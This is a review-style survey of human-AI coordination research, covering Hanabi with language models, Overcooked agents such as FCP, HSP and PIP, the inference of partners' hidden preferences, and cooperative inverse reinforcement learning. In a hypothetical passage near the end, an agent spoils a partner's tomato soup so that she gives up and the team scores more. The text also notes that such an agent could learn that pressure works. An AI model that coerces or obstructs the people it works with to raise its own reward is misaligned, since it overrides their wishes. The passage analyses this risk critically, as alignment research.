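With Watson, the reasoning models generally averaged more than 13 points and the non-reasoning models less than 10. Sherlock raised the best models to between 15 and 18 but lowered the scores of most non-reasoning models. With Mycroft, OpenAI's o3 scored about 1.2 points lower than with Sherlock, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 3.7 lower. Poor bookkeeping, which has nothing to do with conventions or values, therefore accounted for some of the missing points. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so their scores don't show what language models can do now.

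R1 scored 14.2 points using Watson with a copy of itself, and 5.43 points with a human proxy. This difference can't be attributed to the partner, because Ramesh and colleagues let a team that loses all its lives keep its points, whereas AH2AC2 gives it zero.

Ramesh and colleagues tested only one pairing of different models, teaming a single copy of Grok-3-mini with one to four copies of the weaker o4-mini. Using Mycroft, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 and teams of Grok-3-mini 14.9, and adding one Grok-3-mini to a team of o4-mini raised its score by about 1.7. The two models' habits evidently didn't clash as badly as those of separately trained self-play agents. In the cat-and-dog game that Hayler and colleagues used, most pairs of different models did poorly. The light in that game has no meaning in advance, while a Hanabi hint has literal content. That may be enough for two cautious models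 to play passably together, though one pairing is too few to settle the matter.

The researchers then trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on about 6,000 examples from o3's games, in which a language model had rated the possible moves. Its average with Sherlock rose from 4.8 to 12.3. The training also helped in a different cooperative game, in which ten copies each name a number without seeing the others' guesses. The numbers must add up to a hidden target, and the group learns only whether its total was too high or too low. The trained model won 73% and 71.5% of games in two runs of 200, compared with 61% and 60.5% before. But all ten players want to reach the same randomly chosen total, so the result leaves open whether the model would be any better at helping someone whose wishes differ from its own.

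### Reading the reason behind a hint

In a more direct test, *LLM-Hanabi* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has the model that gives a hint write down its reason, and the model that receives the hint write down what it takes the reason to be. Another language model then judges how well the two statements match. Models that were better at working out the reason also scored more points, with a correlation of 0.76. Skill at predicting how a partner would interpret one's own hint correlated less strongly with the score, at 0.58.

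Liang and colleagues conclude that understanding a partner's reasons matters more than predicting the partner's interpretation. The correlations don't establish this, because a more capable model may be better at everything. Even if they are right, the reason for a hint is typically that the partner should play or keep a certain card, and a model can fully understand that without knowing whether its partner likes taking risks.

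Later models don't always act on such reasons even when their own hints are helpful. Fukushima and colleagues paired GPT-5.4, in games completed by April 2026, with a rewritten version of Full, the program that treats hints as requests. When Full played a card, it beat the literal odds by 24.7 percentage points, so GPT-5.4's choice of hints must have conveyed something beyond their literal content. But 96% of the cards GPT-5.4 itself played were certain to fit. That is so cautious that its plays reveal almost nothing about whether it could read an implied message. (The researchers stopped most games after 30 rounds, so the scores aren't comparable with those of full games.)

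Softmax's online *Hanabi* league, which had run 210 rounds by September 2026, offers a way to isolate the effect of written conventions. The language model Claude plays all four seats, and entrants submit only a prompt. Since the model and the goal stay the same, differences in average score would come from what the entrants wrote. The public standings use a rating instead of average score, even though Softmax warns that ratings can't separate players who always tie.

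### What a clone of someone's moves leaves out

Fukushima and Puphal tested how much of people's play a clone retains. They trained one clone on 1,700 of the human games that AH2AC2 made public, and another on games played by a level 5 off-belief learning agent. The human clone was so fragile that it scored zero in every game with a copy of itself, so they paired it with the level 5 agent.

It had learned the most common convention well. When it played its newest card just after a colour hint had touched that card, it beat the literal odds by 59.9 percentage points, about the same as level 5. But when it played a card after a colour hint about a different card, it did 5.7 points worse than the odds, whereas people do 61.3 points better. When it played its newest card and no hint had touched that card, the play failed 95.5% of the time.

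Fukushima and Puphal conclude that cloning preserves frequent conventions and loses rare ones. Unhinted plays of the newest card make up only about 1% of plays in the public games, so a clone has few examples to learn from. But their choice of partner makes the evidence less clear. Level 5 hardly ever uses a hint about one card to request another, so a person who expected such requests from it would probably make some of the same mistakes. The clone of level 5 did better with this partner, but it had learned from games without finesses, so it did not expect such requests.

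Fukushima and Puphal didn't measure the AH2AC2 proxies, which learned from about 60 times as many two-player games and were then refined. Fukushima and Puphal's clones of level 5 became more faithful with more data, so the proxies may have kept the rare conventions too. The single game that Dizdarević and colleagues annotated contains no finesse, but one game is little evidence of whether the proxies kept those conventions.

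Even a perfect clone would represent only what people do. A player might like to leave the last card of each stack for her partner, although it sometimes wastes a turn. The clone would copy this habit without representing whether she does it out of kindness, superstition or a mistaken idea of good strategy. An agent that learned to accommodate the habit would look considerate, but it would accommodate a mistake in the same way.

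Refinement could then remove the habit, because it rewards the proxy for points and discourages moves that people make for other reasons, unless the penalty for drifting from human play is strong enough to preserve them. The more a proxy improves on the people it imitates, the more its behaviour reflects the official score. This makes it a more robust partner for testing conventions but a worse one for testing whether an agent respects wishes that lower the score.

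Proxies also have no opinion of the agents they play with. Proxies that perfectly copied how Siu and colleagues' participants played could have reproduced the scores, but not the participants' preference for SmartBot.

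## Overcooked with human partners

Hanabi players need hints because they can't see their own cards. In the standard version of Overcooked, players can see everything except what their partner will do next, so an agent and a person need a shared code much less.

### What each kitchen demands

Carroll and colleagues call their cramped kitchen Cramped Room, the ring-shaped one Coordination Ring, and the one where the cooks have to pass ingredients across Forced Coordination. In their other two layouts, the main problem is how to divide the work. Asymmetric Advantages puts the cooks in separate rooms, one close to the serving counter and the other close to the ingredients, so each cook should do the jobs that are quickest from their own room. In Counter Circuit, either cook can make soup alone by walking around a long counter, but handing onions over it is faster.

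In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) measured how much these kitchens depend on conventions. They trained ten self-play agents for each layout and compared the agents' scores when paired with copies of themselves to their scores when paired with one another.

| Layout | With own copy | With other agents | With other agents, after wider practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
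| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In the first two layouts, separately trained agents worked together almost perfectly. They did much worse in the other three, but Gessler and colleagues suspected that this was often because a new partner led them into situations they had never practised. They illustrate this with a variant of the cat-and-dog game. Alice can press any of several buttons, but the bulb that lights up always has an odd number for one animal and an even number for the other. Bob can therefore always tell the animal from the bulb, but Bobs trained by self-play still failed with new partners because they had only seen the bulbs that their own Alice used.

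To test this in Overcooked, they collected situations from games between different agents and had each agent practise from them with a copy of itself. The last column shows the results. In Forced Coordination, the gap between an agent's score with its copy and its score with others shrank from 61 points to 8. The evidence is weaker for Coordination Ring, where agents scored 269 with their copies after this training and a gap of 71 points remained. Clashes between agents that move clockwise and agents that move anticlockwise could explain this gap. However, *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) found distinct playing styles only in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so it is still unclear how much Coordination Ring depends on conventions.

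Conventions matter much more when one cook can't see the recipe. In one such kitchen, self-play agents averaged 154 points with copies of themselves and −55 with other agents. Training with a wider range of partners raised the average with other agents only to −17.

### Training with an imitation of people

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues asked whether an agent would work better with people if it had practised with a model of them. They recorded about 16 games between people in each layout, used some of these to train a clone that imitated human players, and then trained an agent to score well with the clone. In most layouts this agent began with self-play, because otherwise it tended to let the clone do all the work. They compared this agent with an ordinary self-play agent and with one trained in a population of three agents.

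The self-play and population agents scored far lower with a human proxy than with themselves, and the clone-trained agent did much better with the proxy than they did. The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five layouts with one of the three agents. The clone-trained agent scored highest in three layouts and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall lead was statistically significant ($p = 0.01$ against self-play), but smaller than with the proxy.

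Carroll and colleagues think the lead shrank because people adapted to the other agents. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always took the same path to the serving counter, even when someone stood in the way, and people learned to keep clear. In the ring, it kept colliding with them until they gave way. The proxy couldn't learn to adapt, so the self-play agent did worse with it than with people.

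Some participants spent their games watching the agent or getting in its way, apparently to see what it would do. The researchers removed 41 games from the analysis, including these. With the removed games included, the lead over self-play narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.06$). Excluding them was reasonable in a study of teamwork, but these players seem to have had goals other than making soup, and the official score couldn't measure how well an agent served those goals.

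Besides resembling people, the clone behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agent that trained with it met a wider range of situations. That variety may also have helped the agent. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation unlikely, but the later results on wider practice make it more plausible.

### Partners at every level of skill

So does the success of Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which trains agents without any human records. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, built it in three steps:

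1. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play.
2. They kept three versions of each: one from before training, one from the point where it reached half its final score, and the finished agent.
3. They trained a new agent to score well with all 96 versions, which no longer learned or changed.

Partners from separate training runs exposed the new agent to different conventions, and earlier versions of those partners exposed it to players who were still bad at the game. Removing the earlier versions from the training pool reduced FCP's deliveries from 10.6 soups per game to 4.7 with a human proxy, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with untrained partners.

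In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games, four in each layout. After every two games, they reported which of the two partners they preferred. They earned ten cents per soup, and the average bonus of $6.74 implies that they and their partners delivered just over three soups per game.

The table compares FCP with the other agents. Each $t$ value is FCP's lead divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 are conventionally significant.

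| FCP compared with | Soups delivered | Stated preference |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained with a human clone | $t = 7.8$ | $t = 2.0$ ($p = 0.047$) |
| Agent from a population of 32 | $t = 8.2$ | $t = 2.5$ ($p = 0.011$) |
| Self-play agent | $t = 12.3$ | $t = 4.9$ ($p < 0.001$) |
| FCP without earlier versions | $t = 14.4$ | $t = 3.0$ ($p = 0.003$) |

FCP clearly scored higher than the clone-trained agent, but the evidence that people liked it better is weak. The preference figures are based on fewer observations, so the two columns can't be used to tell whether FCP's lead was larger in score or in preference. In another comparison, the clone-trained and population agents did not differ significantly in soups delivered, yet people preferred the clone-trained one ($p = 0.003$).

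Strouse and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the agents moved. FCP spent the most time moving, about 35% of each game, which suggests that it and its partner blocked each other less. In kitchens with two pots, FCP also used both almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. The researchers describe this as alignment with people's preferences over pots. But they measured only how often people used each pot, which doesn't show whether people cared which one they used.

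Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) needs a known, fixed reward. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), which introduced the method, says that FCP isn't designed to infer human preferences and doesn't guarantee that the agent will respect them. An FCP agent would have no reason to accommodate a player who simply dislikes onions, an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023).

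### What "intention" means in a 2026 study

A more recent agent, PIP, appears to come closer to learning what its partner wants. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*. They tested it with people in Burrito, a related cooking game from *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025). The cooks chop and grill fillings, boil rice, assemble burritos and wash plates. In their version, each cook sees only a 7×7 window around them, so the partner is often out of sight. In Overcooked itself, they tested PIP only with simulated partners.

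PIP predicts where its partner is, where the partner will be up to 20 steps later, and what the partner will do. For the near future, it learns to predict

$$q_t \propto \sum_{k=1}^{9} 0.9^{\,k-1}\,\mathbf{1}[a_{t+k}],$$

where $a_{t+k}$ is the partner's action $k$ steps from now and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ records which of the possible actions it was. In other words, the target is a tally of the partner's next nine actions in which earlier ones count for more. A second tally, starting ten steps ahead, captures the partner's longer-term tendencies.

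So "intention" here means upcoming movements and actions. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for something slightly larger, a subgoal such as picking up an onion. Neither definition includes the reason for the action. By either one, a partner who fetches an onion because the pot needs it has the same intention as a partner who fetches it because they enjoy the job. PIP also learns to use its predictions by training on the game's own rewards, which don't depend on what the partner enjoys.

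In the human test, 66 people played one two-minute game with each of three agents, in random order and without knowing which was which. Two of the agents, GAMMA and GOAT, came from earlier methods that use a neural network to generate practice partners. Yang and colleagues retrained both for the narrower view.

| | PIP | GOAT | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 476.0 | 370.4 | 355.7 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 48 | 8 | 10 |
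| Predictability (1–7) | 4.83 | 3.11 | 3.33 |
| Adaptability (1–7) | 4.89 | 3.11 | 3.29 |

PIP's leads in reward and ranking were both statistically significant. People's preference for PIP was much clearer than their preference between FCP and the clone-trained agent. This is strong evidence that people found PIP a better partner for making burritos, but it doesn't show that PIP had any information about their wishes beyond what they were about to do.

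### Who adapted to whom?

An agent and a person may play well together for at least three reasons. The agent may adapt to the person, the person may adapt to the agent, or the kitchen may require so little coordination that neither has to adapt.

If the agent is adapting, its choices should change when its partner behaves differently in the same situation. An experimenter could have a partner walk clockwise in some games and anticlockwise in others, and see whether the agent follows. Carroll and colleagues noticed that their clone-trained agent usually adapted to a person's route when carrying onions but kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate. A high average score with many partners is weaker evidence of adaptation because, as Ni and colleagues point out, an agent may settle on one fixed policy that works fairly well with everybody.

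Another test is to cut off the agent's information about its partner. Yang and colleagues blocked PIP's predictions from influencing its moves. Its score with simulated partners fell, especially with those who were out of sight most often. Those partners were fixed programs that couldn't adapt to PIP, so the drop shows that PIP was using its predictions. The role of the predictions is less certain with people, who had two minutes to learn each agent's habits and rated PIP the most predictable of the three. Part of PIP's lead with them may come from being easier to adapt to. Repeating the test with human partners would help separate the two effects.

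Experimenters can see how much people adapt by keeping the agent fixed over many games. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) analysed 23 people who each played 20 games in Cramped Room with the same self-play agent, and 18 pairs of people who played together. The human pairs improved steadily, while scores with the agent stayed flat.

People adapted to the agent even though the scores stayed flat. Over the 20 games, they took on a growing share of the deliveries. McDonald and Gonzalez explain that the agent could do most of the job alone, which hid any improvement in the person's play. Researchers studying adaptation therefore need to record who does which job as well as the total score. If the agent can also learn between games, they can't tell even from a rising score which of the two has changed.

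It is unclear why people took over the deliveries. They may have worked out which jobs the agent was slow to do, or they may have preferred serving soup to fetching onions. A preference of that kind could explain the "mistake" of the cook who went for a plate when the pot needed an onion. The total score would not reveal such a preference, because the team delivered about the same number of soups either way.

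A solo score helps show how much a kitchen needs coordination. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a test in Coordination Ring with 25 people, which compared the agents' scores with those a person achieved alone and with an expert human partner. Only CoMeDi did better than the expert partner ($p = 0.045$). Without the solo score, a reader couldn't tell whether a score in between reflected teamwork or one player's work.

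PIP's lead may also come partly from cooking quickly alone. In Burrito's most open kitchen, a single cook can complete an order in 137 steps, and the games with people lasted 1,200 steps, so a fast agent could earn a lot there without help. Comparing the agents' scores when each is paired with a partner who stands still would show how much of PIP's lead depends on working with someone.

Comparing separately trained agents, as Gessler and colleagues did, is an easier way to check the kitchen itself. The gap in Cramped Room was only 2 points, so a good score there is poor evidence of skill at handling unfamiliar conventions. People may still find the agents hard to work with. When Gessler and colleagues played with some of the older agents in that room and left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. *Improving Human-AI Coordination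 through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), which introduced GOAT, tested its agents with 40 people in only the two most complex layouts, partly to avoid kitchens that are too easy.

### What ratings add to scores

Two agents can deliver the same number of soups even if one constantly blocks its partner, and questionnaires can detect the difference. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) had 73 people rate six agents on separate statements, including whether the agent adapted to them, was consistent and often got in their way. In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked 130 people how well they understood the agent's intentions and how much it contributed. *NestRL* (2026) distinguishes a partner that takes the initiative from one that adjusts to the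 person. Its 25 participants played two rounds of five games with each agent, which gave them time to notice this difference.

Ratings are less reliable as evidence of who adapted. A participant who has learned to step aside will have fewer collisions and may credit the agent. In Burrito, PIP came first in all six survey categories, which could mean that it was better in each or that people were pleased with a partner that helped them score. Where participants earn money for each soup, as they did with FCP, they also have a financial reason to like a productive partner. Their preference for the clone-trained agent over the population agent is more informative because they earned about the same with both.

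The comments that Strouse and colleagues collected show that people don't always want a partner who adapts. One participant liked partners who picked a job and stuck to it, because that left the other job free. Another moved more slowly than the agent, and so preferred partners who would take tomatoes and plates from them. This participant may have been trying to make more soup, or may have wanted something useful to do. An agent that left the participant with nothing to do could have scored just as well in a kitchen where one cook can do nearly everything.

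## Overcooked when the partner has hidden preferences

A cook in Overcooked may want to make tomato soup even though onion soup scores faster. The official score doesn't reflect this preference, and an agent trained only with partners who pursue that score has never encountered it. Yu, Gao and colleagues designed a kitchen to test this problem in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023). They also trained an agent with partners who had rewards of their own, and it handled the problem much better.

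### Onions in the tomato soup

The kitchen, called Distant Tomato, has two recipes, one with three onions and one with three tomatoes. Either soup earns 20 points. Tomato soup cooks in 10 time steps and onion soup in 20, but the tomatoes are so far away that the extra walking takes more time than the faster cooking saves. A soup that mixes the two ingredients earns nothing.

Yu and colleagues first trained an agent by Fictitious Co-Play. Every partner in its training pool had settled on onion soup, so the agent learned only to fetch onions. When a person had started a tomato soup, the agent dropped an onion into the pot and made the soup worthless.

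The agent also lost points because of that mistake. Even an agent that cared only about the official score would have done better by adding a tomato or leaving the pot alone. The agent failed because it couldn't cope with an unfamiliar habit, and it didn't need to care what the person wanted to fix this.

### Practice partners with rewards of their own

The method that Yu and colleagues proposed, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), gives some practice partners a hidden reward. One player maximises the official reward, $R_t$, and the other maximises $R_w$, which only that player can see. The hidden reward is a weighted sum of events in the game:

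$$R_w(s, a_1, a_2) = \sum_j w_j\, \phi_j(s, a_1, a_2),$$

where $\phi_j$ records whether event $j$ has just happened and $w_j$ is the number of points the partner gets for it. Training then goes as follows:

1. The program draws the weights at random from short lists. In Distant Tomato, picking up a tomato is worth 0, 10 or 20 points to the partner, putting an onion in a pot −10, 0 or 10, and delivering a soup −10 or 0. One more weight, 0 or 1, decides whether the partner cares about the official score at all.
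2. For each set of weights, a partner learns to maximise its hidden reward alongside a team-mate who pursues the official score. The experiment used 36 sets.
3. Different weights often lead to the same behaviour, so the program filters the partners. It counts how often each event happens in a partner's games. Starting from one partner chosen at random, it keeps adding the partner whose counts differ most from those already chosen, until it has 18.
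4. Another 18 partners, trained on the official score with a bonus for variety, complete the pool.
5. The final agent practises with partners drawn at random from the pool. The partners no longer learn, and the agent's goal is the official score. It remembers the game so far, so it can adjust to what its partner has been doing.

Without the filtering, the pool kept all 36 partners with hidden rewards, and the agent's score with a human proxy in Counter Circuit fell from about 107 to 80 in one cook's position and 89 in the other's.

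### Scripted cooks and real ones

Yu and colleagues compared HSP with three methods whose practice partners all pursued the official score: Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) and two relatives that reward variety in the pool, MEP and TrajDiv. The table gives the results for Distant Tomato. "Tomato Placement" is a hand-written program that does nothing but put tomatoes into pots, and a second program spends half its time on that and half on delivering soup. (The averages for people combine both cooks' positions.)

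| | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with Tomato Placement | 15.6 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Score with the program that also delivers | 177.9 | 180.4 | 164.8 | 234.6 |
| Wrong additions to a tomato pot, with people | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Correct additions to a tomato pot, with people | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Average score with people | 336 | 328 | 322 | 319 |

With Tomato Placement as the partner, the HSP agent's team served about 14 soups per game, while the other teams served about one. The gap is large, but both the kitchen and the partner were designed to expose the weakness of onion-only practice. The HSP agent's lead was much smaller with the program that also delivers soup.

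In Distant Tomato, the agents were trained with a bonus for fetching a tomato when a pot held only tomatoes, another for putting a tomato where it belonged, and a penalty for starting a tomato soup. In the other kitchens, such bonuses faded to nothing by the end of training, but here they faded only to half. An agent whose partners never touched tomatoes would have had little chance to earn these bonuses, so the bonuses alone don't explain the result of the comparison. But the HSP agent learned to help with tomato soup partly because its designers rewarded it for doing so.

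The human study had 60 volunteers, divided equally among five kitchens. Over 90% had never played Overcooked. They first played freely with all four agents, for as long as they liked, and ranked them by helpfulness. Each volunteer then played 24 games with instructions to score as high as possible. The researchers slowed the agents down because earlier testers had found that a much faster partner left them with little to do.

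After the free play, people preferred HSP to each of the other agents in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where MEP ranked above it. In Distant Tomato, they generally agreed that HSP was the best partner, and it was the only agent that ever added a tomato to a tomato soup. Its average score there was the lowest of the four, but the differences were small compared with the spread between games (standard deviations of 59 to 82 points), so the four scores are best treated as about equal.

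People clearly preferred one agent even though it didn't score higher, which suggests that they valued something the score doesn't measure, such as being able to make the soup they chose. The evidence is limited, because only 12 people played in this kitchen and they ranked the agents before the scored games. Even someone who cared only about points might have disliked the three agents that spoiled soups during free play.

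HSP also did better where there was no choice of soup. In Counter Circuit, which has only onions, it averaged about 157 points with people, compared with 136 for the next best agent, and passed more onions across the counter. So at least part of its advantage probably came from training with a wider range of partner behaviour, the same benefit that Fictitious Co-Play gets from unskilled partners.

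### Hidden rewards in later tests

HSP is now an old agent, but researchers still use hidden rewards to build test partners. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) built such partners for Overcooked and a football game. Each partner's reward combined its own preferences with the official reward, to stop it from sabotaging the team. Wang and colleagues divided each agent's score by the score of a team-mate trained specially for that partner, so that awkward partners didn't distort the comparison. Among five agents tested with human players, HSP came third in Coordination Ring and first in Counter Circuit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that preferences over hand-picked events may not represent what real partners want.

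*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) used partners with rewards for jobs such as boiling rice or washing dishes. In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested PIP with partners who each had at most three such preferences, for example gaining 20 points or losing 30 for washing a plate. All these studies still measured the agent's success by the official reward.

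### A hidden reward for every habit

Hidden rewards can represent a very wide range of partners. Yu and colleagues prove in Lemma 5.1 that for any fixed policy $\pi$, there is a hidden reward that makes $\pi$ the partner's half of a Nash equilibrium in the game where the partner receives the hidden reward and its team-mate receives the official one.

The proof starts with the partner's policy and lets the team-mate respond to it as well as possible under the official reward. It then treats the team-mate as part of the kitchen and works backwards to a reward that makes the partner's policy optimal. Players also get a bonus, scaled by a number $\alpha$, for keeping their choices varied, so they take better actions more often instead of every time. If only the next action counts, the hidden reward is

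$$R_w(s,a) = b(s) + \alpha \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a^{*} \mid s)},$$

where $a^{*}$ is the partner's most frequent action in situation $s$ and $b(s)$ can be any number. Take a cook who reaches for a tomato 80% of the time and an onion 20% of the time. With $\alpha = 1$, her behaviour fits a reward that puts the tomato $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ points above the onion. When later steps count too, the formula gains terms for the future, but $b(s)$ stays free, so infinitely many rewards fit the same cook.

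The lemma covers people who act consistently and don't adapt to their partner. A suitable mixture of hidden rewards can produce any habits the agent might meet in such people, and Yu and colleagues prove that an agent trained on the right mixture will earn close to the highest possible official score with the real population. This training doesn't require knowing which habits reflect a preference.

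The same lemma is a problem for anyone who wants to learn what a partner values, because it supplies a reward that fits the partner's behavior whether or not the partner wants anything. If a player walks clockwise because her last partner did, her behavior still fits a reward for walking clockwise.

The same doubt applies to the tomato cook. In Distant Tomato, the players do well if they use the same ingredient and waste the soup if they mix ingredients, so choosing a soup is a coordination problem. One cook may choose tomatoes because she loves tomato soup. Another may choose them because everyone in her last kitchen did, and she expects her new partner to do the same. The second cook is following a convention and would happily switch to onions if someone suggested it. If both make the same moves in this kitchen, an observer can't tell from a record of those moves which cook is following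 a convention.

### Wants and ways of choosing

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, where the planner is whatever turns her wants into behaviour, including her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy and any reward at all, some planner connects the two. The tomato cook's behaviour is therefore compatible with each of these descriptions:

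| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Tomato soup | Sensibly |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine |
| To follow her routine | By taking the greatest immediate reward |
| To avoid tomato soup | By reliably working against her own wants |

Each description can fit everything she would do anywhere, so watching her in more kitchens won't settle which one is right. In Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis, the ambiguity remains even though the observer is assumed to know her whole policy already.

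The obvious reply is to choose the simplest description. They answer that the second and third descriptions are hardly longer than a bare account of what she does, while a realistic account of a person's goals and biases would be very long. This part of the argument is informal and less convincing. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest description that generates all of it might well include people's actual goals, much as a few physical laws can summarise a huge number of observations.

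The last row of the table is harder to rule out. Reversing both the wants and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so a preference for simplicity counts against the reversed version by only a small, fixed amount. No observation can strengthen the case against it, because the original and reversed versions predict the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. These opposite goals lead to the same move. In practice, we could tell them apart by watching her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

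### Which assumptions help

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone can't supply them. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes.

The commonest assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that the person is rational apart from some random error. This rules out the cook who works against herself, but *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that a smaller ambiguity survives. Behaviour fixes the reward only up to changes of the form

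$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $\Phi$ gives each situation an arbitrary value. In effect, the new reward could pay a cook five points for picking up a tomato and take them back when she puts it down. She would behave exactly as before.

Observing the same person in different conditions can reduce this second ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that if the environments differ enough, what an observer learns carries over to new ones, even if the reward isn't fully determined. An assistant can create some of this variety itself. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) gives the example of an assistant that unlocks doors in a maze for a person whose destination it doesn't know. Each time it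 opens a different set of doors, the person's route rules out some of the possible destinations. The method needs a partner who responds optimally or with a known kind of error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires only a stated limit on how far the person's behaviour falls short of optimal.

None of these assumptions about rationality is enough to separate the two tomato cooks. The cook following a convention is perfectly rational, because if she expects her partner to add tomatoes, adding tomatoes is the best way to earn official points. To tell her from the cook who loves tomato soup, an observer also has to know what she expects of her partner, or to vary those expectations separately from her tastes.

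### Accommodating a wish without serving it

Even if the observer has solved this problem and knows that the cook loves tomato soup, it doesn't follow that an agent trained by HSP would serve her wish. HSP training selects the policy with the highest average official score over the possible partners, so a partner's wishes affect the result only through the partner's actions. The agent adds a tomato because an onion would waste a soup worth 20 points, so it accommodates her wish as a means to a higher score. The extra bonuses in Distant Tomato don't change this, because the agent would also earn them with a partner who hated tomatoes.

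The difference would show with a partner who stops pursuing her preference when the agent obstructs her. In a hypothetical game, if the agent helps her make tomato soup, the pair serve 14 tomato soups for 280 points. If it instead spoils her first pot, she gives up on tomatoes, and the pair serve 16 onion soups for 320 points. Spoiling the pot earns the higher official score. But if each tomato soup is worth an extra 5 points to her, helping produces 350 points in all, and an agent that gave her wishes equal weight would help.

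HSP agents have little opportunity to learn such tactics, because their practice partners' policies are fixed and never give in to pressure. Their helpfulness towards a tomato lover therefore depends partly on training with partners that don't yield. Real people do adapt, as Yu and colleagues point out, so an agent that kept learning from games with them could discover that pressure works. The human study shows no sign of this. In Coordination Ring, HSP was the only agent that made way for people blocking its path.

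A person who just wants her soup may not care why the agent helps. Yu and colleagues treat people's feedback as more fundamental than the score, and HSP did well on that feedback. But they used the feedback to evaluate the agent after training, so it could not affect the agent's goal.

Designers can make an agent serve its partner's preferences by including them in the agent's own reward, as assistance games do by definition. A smaller step is to adjust which tasks the agent itself favours. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) gives agents the official reward plus a private one for delivering dishes, potting onions or plating soup, with settings labelled "Encourage", "Neutral" and "Discourage". This can change how the work is divided, but the agent is still not rewarded for satisfying its partner.

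Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, do give the partner's satisfaction a weight. With two players, their agent maximises

$$R_1 = r_1 + \lambda\, r_2,$$

where $r_1$ is the reward it has for itself, $r_2$ is the partner's and $\lambda$ is its altruism. A positive $\lambda$ makes it helpful, zero makes it selfish and a negative value makes it spiteful. The same formula describes the people it learns from, which creates another ambiguity, since a chef who blocks the pot may like standing there or may dislike his colleague. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing everyone in at least two sufficiently different groups can separate the two explanations. The proof assumes that the players know each other's rewards and are in equilibrium.

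One test used a simplified Overcooked kitchen with three simulated chefs, who worked in pairs. One liked delivering, one liked cooking and one liked both, and all were selfish or slightly spiteful. The program's error in estimating the chefs' own rewards was 0.016 when it had games from all three pairings and 0.225 when it had the same number of games from a single pairing. Random guessing would give an error of 1.

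An AI partner then replaced one chef. When the AI used rewards inferred from all three pairings, raising $\lambda$ improved the remaining chef's results almost as much as if the AI had known the true rewards. When it used an older inference method that misjudged those rewards, raising $\lambda$ did not help the chef and sometimes left him worse off.

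## Assistance games, where only the human knows the goal

Hidden-Utility Self-Play trains an agent with partners who have preferences of their own, but rewards the agent only for the official score. In an assistance game, the agent receives the same reward as the human and has to learn what that reward depends on. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed this game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a formal definition of the problem of aligning a machine's values with a person's.

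### One change to the rules

The players are a human and an assistant, which the literature usually calls a robot. Before play begins, chance draws a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the human wants. She sees it and the robot doesn't, although both know how likely each value was. At every step, both players see the situation $s$ and each other's actions, $a_H$ and $a_R$, and both receive the reward $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$. They look for the pair of policies that maximises

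$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_{H,t}, a_{R,t}; \theta)\right],$$

where $\pi_H$ can depend on $\theta$ and $\pi_R$ only on what the robot has seen.

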